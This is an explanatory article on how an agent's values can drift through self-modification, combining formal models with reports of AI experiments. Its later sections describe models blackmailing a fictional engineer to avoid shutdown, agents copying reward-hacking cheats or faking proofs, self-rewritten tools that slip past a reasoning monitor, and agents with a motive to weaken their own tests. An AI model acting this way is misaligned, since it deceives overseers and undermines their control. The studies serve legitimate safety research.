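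These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues describe an agent that comes close to the limit, but they don't claim that most agents would. Their model also leaves out humans who might step in. The loss matters only to someone who discounts the distant future less than the agent does. That probably includes most designers, who may use discounting because planning far ahead takes too much computation, not because they think later years matter less.

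A less capable agent might also be unable to tell which changes would preserve its goals. The article on preference stability points out that such an agent would want a safe way to improve itself but might not know of one.

### Changes that destroy the ability to learn

An agent that has made a bad change might still recover if it can learn from its mistakes. But Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that self-modification can damage this ability too.

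One of their examples is a program that learns to label points on a line as plus or minus. It learns a curve and labels a point plus if the curve is above zero there. A straight line can fit any labels for two points, but it can't fit three points labelled plus, minus, plus. A curve with more bends can fit more points. If the program's curves are flexible enough to fit any labels for ten points, then fitting ten examples perfectly is no evidence that it will label an eleventh correctly. The VC dimension of a family of rules, a standard measure of its flexibility, is the largest number of points the family can fit whatever their labels.

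Now suppose the program can give itself more flexible curves whenever they improve its score. Wang and colleagues consider all the rules it could ever reach through such revisions. They prove that the program is still guaranteed to learn if and only if this whole collection has finite VC dimension. Being guaranteed to learn means that, with enough examples, the program will probably come close to the best rule available, wherever the examples come from. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough to guarantee this.

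An agent can lose this guarantee through a series of changes that each look like an improvement. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens when an agent's goal includes a bonus for flexibility and the agent can always become more flexible without fitting its data any worse. Such an agent keeps approving changes that make it more flexible. Even without the bonus, an agent could lose the guarantee unless something limits its flexibility.

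Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it reduces errors on a separate set of examples by a clear margin and stays within a limit on flexibility that was in place before the agent saw those examples. With high probability, every accepted change reduces the true error rate by at least some minimum amount, which limits the number of possible changes. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best possible rate is 10% and each change must gain at least one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 changes.

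However, the agent might have a reason to weaken the tests themselves, so the tests would need a safeguard, and that safeguard would need its own. Wang and colleagues suggest approving a change to the tests only if it keeps the limit on flexibility, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

These results concern predicting labels, not values, and they assume that all the examples come from one unchanging source. An agent that loses the guarantee may also still learn in practice. But people correct an AI system partly by giving it examples and feedback to learn from. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) builds on the work of Wang and colleagues to argue that a system could keep performing well in the short term while changes to how it learns make later correction less effective. Its designers might not notice until they tried to correct it.

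### How small steps add up

A simple model shows how far an agent's values could move through small changes alone. In this model, the agent's values are an arrow in a space with many dimensions, one for each thing the agent might care about. The arrow's direction represents the agent's priorities. We can measure alignment between two sets of values by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 100% if they point the same way and 0% if they are at right angles.

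Suppose each revision turns the arrow 5 degrees in a random direction. The cosine of 5 degrees is 0.9962, so every version is 99.6% aligned with the one before. To compare a version with the first one, let θ be the angle between them before a revision. Afterwards their alignment is

cos 5° cos θ + sin 5° sin θ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the direction of the turn and the direction back to the first version. Since the turn is random, the term with φ averages out to zero. Each revision therefore multiplies the expected alignment with the first version by 0.9962.

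| Revisions | Expected alignment with the first version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 500 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 2% |

The expected alignment approaches zero, which is also the average alignment of an arrow pointing in a random direction. Enough small random changes therefore have the same effect as random replacement, and an agent might accept every one of them even though it would never accept the replacement.

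Random turns partly cancel out, so steady pressure in one direction would cause more drift. If every revision turned the arrow the same way, it would be at right angles to its original direction after only 18 revisions.

An agent's values can drift even if each version must approve the next. Suppose each version accepts only successors that are at least 99% aligned with itself, and each successor is 99.6% aligned with the version before it. Every revision passes, but no version checks how far the values have moved in total.

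*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* makes the same point with a weaker pill, which reduces Gandhi's reluctance to murder by 1%. Someone offers him $1 million to take it, and he accepts, since he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. Then he gets the same offer again. Suppose the original Gandhi is willing to go down to 95% of his reluctance but no further. After five pills, the Gandhi deciding whether to take a sixth cares slightly less about pacifism and is happy to go down to 90%. If each successive Gandhi is willing to accept another 5% reduction, he eventually kills everyone in sight.

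Everitt's realistic agent avoids this trap because it predicts what its successors will choose and judges the whole future by its present goal. A Gandhi with the same foresight would know before he took the first pill that he would go on to take a sixth. He could then refuse every pill, or take five and make sure he stopped there. The essay suggests that he swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. He needs an outside threat because, after five pills, he would rather move the limit to 90%.

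In the model with arrows, the agent could compare each new version with the first one instead of the previous one. If it rejected any version less than 95% aligned with the original, it would typically reach the limit after about 13 revisions. It could keep changing after that, but at least half of all random revisions made at the limit would take it too far from the original, and it would have to reject them. This works only if the agent has an accurate copy of its original values, can measure its distance from them, and keeps obeying the rule after its values have changed.

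### Telling drift from correction

Comparing every version with the original prevents drift, but it can also prevent improvement. An agent might find that two of its values conflict and give one up after careful thought. Its values would then differ from the original ones, but the value it gave up may have been a mistake. Street's constructivist would expect this sort of change.

In *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), Armstrong imagined himself becoming more altruistic in steps until he valued practically everything, living or not. In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that he would show this series to a young AI as an example of how not to extrapolate someone's values. He then imagined the AI asking which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbade it. Another commenter imagined Yudkowsky asking the AI to make him clever enough to answer, and the AI asking him for a general rule about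 which upgrades were safe.

Readers disagreed about where Armstrong's series went wrong. One blamed the first step, because "more altruism" is too vague to preserve anyone's values. Another blamed the last step, because only the earlier ones had reasons behind them. A third doubted that the original Armstrong should have a veto at all, and imagined a white man in the 18th century who objects to rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. The man would be wrong to reject the reasoning, even though he correctly predicted where it led.

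One commenter proposed a compromise that would still give a racist some room to improve. People could move two or three steps from their present values, and later change that number if they approved of doing so under their revised values. In the model with arrows, three steps of 5 degrees would leave the agent at least 96.6% aligned with its original values. This would limit the damage from drift but delay a correction that needed ten steps. And if the agent can keep raising the limit, its values could again drift far from where they started.

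An agent could look for evidence about whether a change is drift or correction. This is easiest when the change depends on facts. If one of Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters works out that a heap of 91 is incorrect and scatters it, the sorter has corrected a mistake without changing its goal. An agent could test for this by giving the new facts to a copy of its original self. If the copy changes its mind too, the original values probably supported the change.

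Another of Armstrong's readers proposed that a copy of the original self could also debate the latest version. But the latest version might win by manipulation or even hypnosis. The reader replied that neither side should be allowed to use methods the other would consider unfair if it knew all the facts. That helps, though the two versions might disagree about what is fair.

The agent could also make several copies of itself and let them revise their values separately. If the revisions were random, the copies would drift apart. After 100 revisions each, two copies would be about 47% aligned on average. If they were still 90% aligned, something other than chance would probably be guiding them, perhaps good reasoning or a bias that all the copies share. Armstrong warned that if many different starting values lead to only a few end points, the process may determine the result more than the starting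 values do. Somebody answered that this convergence might instead mean that objective morality exists.

An agent can get evidence about whether its values are changing at random and whether new facts explain the change. It is much harder for the agent to tell whether a change in its most basic values is a correction, because the standard it would use to judge the change may be what changed.

### People who revise their own emotions

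A machine might be able to store its goal separately from the rest of its program. Omohundro expected AI systems to write their goals down explicitly and guard them, so that later versions could be checked against them. People can't make such a record of what they value. For example, nobody can measure exactly how much they love their brother and compare it with the year before.

People don't meet the other conditions of Everitt's theorem either. They choose imperfectly, and they are often bad at predicting how a change will affect their later choices. For example, a kind woman might take a job at a ruthless company because she assumes, like the ignorant agent, that she will go on acting as she does now.

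Protecting one's present values at all costs isn't a good answer for people. The blogger erratio asks whether it would be right to force the murder pill on Gandhi if a serial killer were hiding under his bed. In a more ordinary case, a depressed man who no longer cares about his friends or his work could use Gandhi's reasoning to refuse treatment, saying it would make him spend his time on things that don't matter. Most people would want him to reconsider.

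Small changes can mislead people as they mislead Gandhi. Suppose a woman finds criticism painful and can buy a treatment that makes her 5% less sensitive to it. She likes the result and buys it again. After 20 treatments she has 36% of her original sensitivity. Each treatment may seem more reasonable than the last, because it bothers her less each time friends tell her she has become careless with their feelings. If the treatment also affects other emotions that depend on the same parts of her brain, the total change may be even larger.

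Ordinary life limits this kind of drift to some extent. People's moods tend to return to their usual level after good or bad luck, and friends complain when someone changes for the worse. The model with arrows has nothing like this to pull a person back. Someone who could edit her brain directly might remove her mood's tendency to return to its usual level and stop caring about her friends' complaints.

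People already use fixed limits against a milder version of the problem. The essay about Gandhi describes its author playing a computer game on a work night and wanting to stop by midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem harmless, and they seem just as harmless at 12:10, so the game goes on until sunrise. The author solves this by committing early in the evening to stop at midnight, and by treating a breach of that limit as a decision to play all night. Midnight is arbitrary, but it is easier to keep to than 12:10 because it stands out.

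The woman could likewise set a limit of three treatments before she has the first. She could also write a letter describing how she wants to treat her friends. Because she might later read her own words differently, it would be safer to give a friend a copy and ask the friend to compare her with the person who wrote the letter, not with the person she was last month.

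## Drift and spillover measured in AI systems

Researchers can compare an AI agent's later behavior with its assigned goal because the goal is written down. Most experiments on drift make this comparison or measure how training changes an agent's behavior. Few involve an agent that rewrites anything about itself, and none of the experiments below lets an agent choose new values. An agent that stops following an assigned goal hasn't necessarily changed its values, since it may never have valued that goal for its own sake.

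In the model with arrows, an agent's values could move through random turns or steady pressure in one direction. Researchers, feedback or other agents pushed nearly all the changes below in a particular direction, so we can learn little from these experiments about whether values drift at random.

### Agents that lose track of a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put language models (programs trained to produce text) in charge of a simulated investment fund, with tools to buy and sell stocks. The system prompt, a set of instructions at the start, gave the model a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model then read news about more profitable rivals and emails from unhappy investors, none of which contained an instruction to change its goal.

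The drift score compares the model's purchases under pressure with those it makes without pressure. If it normally puts 80% of its budget into low-emission companies but only 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. A model that sticks to its goal better than usual scores 0, not a negative number, so random variation alone can produce a positive average. For example, if half the runs were 0.1 above the usual share and half were 0.1 below, the average score would be 0.05.

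Arike and colleagues tested two models from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and two from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). When the system prompt simply stated the goal of cutting emissions, the models' drift scores were between 0.25 and 0.37. When the goal was profit and the messages favoured cutting emissions, the scores were between 0.51 and 0.93. These scores are too large to be random variation. Telling the models to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift in every case.

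The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to have. For instance, one email included the argument that higher profits would help pension funds. Some of the apparent drift may therefore have been movement towards values the models already had.

In a harder test, the models were instructed to make money first so that they could cut emissions later, switching goals once the fund had grown enough. Longer money-making phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, though it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold.

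Arike and colleagues found signs that the models drifted because they copied the pattern of their earlier replies, rather than because making money had become a terminal value for them. When the researchers replaced the money-making phase with one long, meaningless message, the models drifted much less, so the length of the text wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the models' own earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings. However, most of the correlations behind the copying explanation weren't statistically significant.

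This drift was directional, and no one had told the models to give up their goal. But the models themselves didn't change, so a new conversation would presumably have restored their original conduct, whereas the theory of self-modifying agents is about lasting changes.

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran a similar test on GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. They then had each model take over a fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted from its assigned goal. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued the drift. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only the two GPT-5 models reliably returned to the original goal.

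Unclear instructions were part of the problem. GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when the system prompt explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including the stocks it already held.

The handover resembles a self-modifying agent in which each new version starts where the previous one left off. In the theory, an agent could limit drift by keeping an accurate copy of its original values. These models had access to the original goal throughout, but several still failed to act on it. The drift they inherited was directional, because pressure had pushed GPT-4o mini towards one particular goal. Menon and colleagues tested only one handover, followed by ten quarters, so their results can't show whether drift would keep growing over many handovers.

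They also tried changing the goal in the system prompt halfway through. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. This looks like the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted, but Qwen3 had readily abandoned its assigned goal when it took over from GPT-4o mini. A tendency to continue whatever is already in the conversation would explain both results.

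### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, came closer to testing a self-modifying agent. Their agents worked as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to 89 files, including emails, health records and finances. After each of several tasks, an agent could rewrite its operating instructions, its way of managing memory, or its tools, depending on the experiment. The underlying language model stayed the same. Das and colleagues then stopped the rewriting and gave the agent new tasks that it could complete safely but in which its new habits might do harm. They gave the same tasks to a copy that had never rewritten anything.

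The agents that had rewritten themselves completed 47% of the new tasks, against 36% for the unchanged copies. Das and colleagues also searched for safety tests that the unchanged copy passed and the rewritten agent failed. The rewritten agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the unchanged copies failed none, but this selection makes the contrast misleading. Across all the versions of the tasks tried during the search, the rewritten agents failed 32% of the time and the unchanged copies 24%. These rates don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use either, because the search was designed to find them.

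Many of the harmful changes had been useful when the agents made them. One agent's tool ended up hiding private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Other agents applied a rule that suited one task to every task. The agents received feedback on whether they had completed a task, but never on whether they had done it safely. This feedback pushed them in one direction, towards completing tasks, and the loss of safety was an unintended side effect.

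This supports the theory's claim that an agent can approve a change for good local reasons and do damage later. It is consistent with the theorem by Everitt and colleagues, because these agents didn't foresee what their changes would do. It doesn't show that the agents' values changed, since an assistant that applies a bad rule in the wrong place may have the same values as before.

Das and colleagues tried to catch the failures of one model, Kimi K2.5, by monitoring the reasoning it wrote before acting. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked less well when the agent had rewritten a tool, because the reasoning could look harmless even when running the tool caused harm.

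Some agents also update the language model itself by training it on their own output. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that this can weaken a model's safety training even when the output contains nothing harmful. The effect is unintended and would outlast any one conversation. But a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests could come from random damage or from pressure in one direction, and we can't tell which from this result alone.

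### Training that affects other conduct

Training aimed at one behaviour can change others, which is called spillover. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a harmful case that Anthropic reported in 2025. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training later misbehaved in unrelated situations. The training pushed the models towards cheating by rewarding it, but nobody intended the wider misbehaviour.

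Spillover can also be useful. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from doing things like blackmailing a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and averaged its rate of misconduct over three tests, of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
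|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct in cases like the tests | 15% |
| Similar cases, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1% |
| Good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice result is the most striking, because in those examples a person faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Training on advice also used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like cases, and it led to better results on a broader check of the model's conduct. Training directly on test-like cases can remove the measured misbehavior without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

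Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can work better than only showing it good actions. That seems likely, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. Claude had rewritten the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should think and act, and this may have improved more than the reasons. Without the rewriting, misconduct fell only to 19%, so giving advice was not enough by itself.

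In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of training on such documents lasted through a later round of training. That round also aimed at harmless conduct, so these results don't show that the benefit would survive training that encouraged harmful conduct.

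People made all these changes deliberately, from outside the systems, so they don't show whether an agent would preserve its own goals. They do show that the size of a change on one test is a poor measure of its size elsewhere. An agent that used a single test to check how far it had moved from its original values could therefore misjudge the distance.

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good aims and conduct, often generalizes poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues had also found that some training carried over badly and didn't claim that their better methods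 solved the problem. But Lindsey's account is a reason not to assume that those methods work everywhere.

Lindsey was describing intended changes that don't reach far enough, not drift. A model could behave badly in a new situation because its values had drifted, or because training never changed how it behaves there. To tell which had happened, researchers would need to know how it behaved in that situation before training. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors like the one Das and colleagues built may therefore become less reliable.

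AI systems have begun to make intended changes to other models. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes Claude training models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and privacy violations. Claude improved the models' scores on public tests for all ten without making them less capable. People chose which failures to reduce, so Claude did not decide what a successor should value. Given what Kutasov and colleagues found, better scores on the targeted tests don't show how the models will behave elsewhere.

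### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's behavior can also change because of what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents tried to solve programming problems. A problem usually came with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions not to write code just to get past a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified.

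When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94% cheated once the record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Results varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

Agents could have taken the label as permission to cheat, or they could simply have learned from the cheat how to pass. Vaid separated these explanations by changing only the label. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Permission evidently matters, but it can't be the whole explanation.

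Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, even when the new problem's record contained no cheat. Their cheating rate was 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

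The change went in one direction, and it could reinforce itself because each new cheat was an example for other agents. This shows that steady pressure can build up among agents without anyone directing each step, although Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The change isn't evidence that the agents' values drifted, because the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were fixed and most of the effect disappeared with a fresh agent. An agent that took "accepted" to mean that cheating was allowed may have changed its belief about the rules without changing its values.

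Cheating has also spread without anyone deliberately introducing it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were trying to prove theorems. One discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The system automatically stored every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fake ones. Soon the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

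The effect of an example is harder to measure when nobody controls which agents see it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that used a message board to share ways to cheat. These agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easier to influence than other agents. Vaid avoided this problem by deciding which agents would see a cheat.
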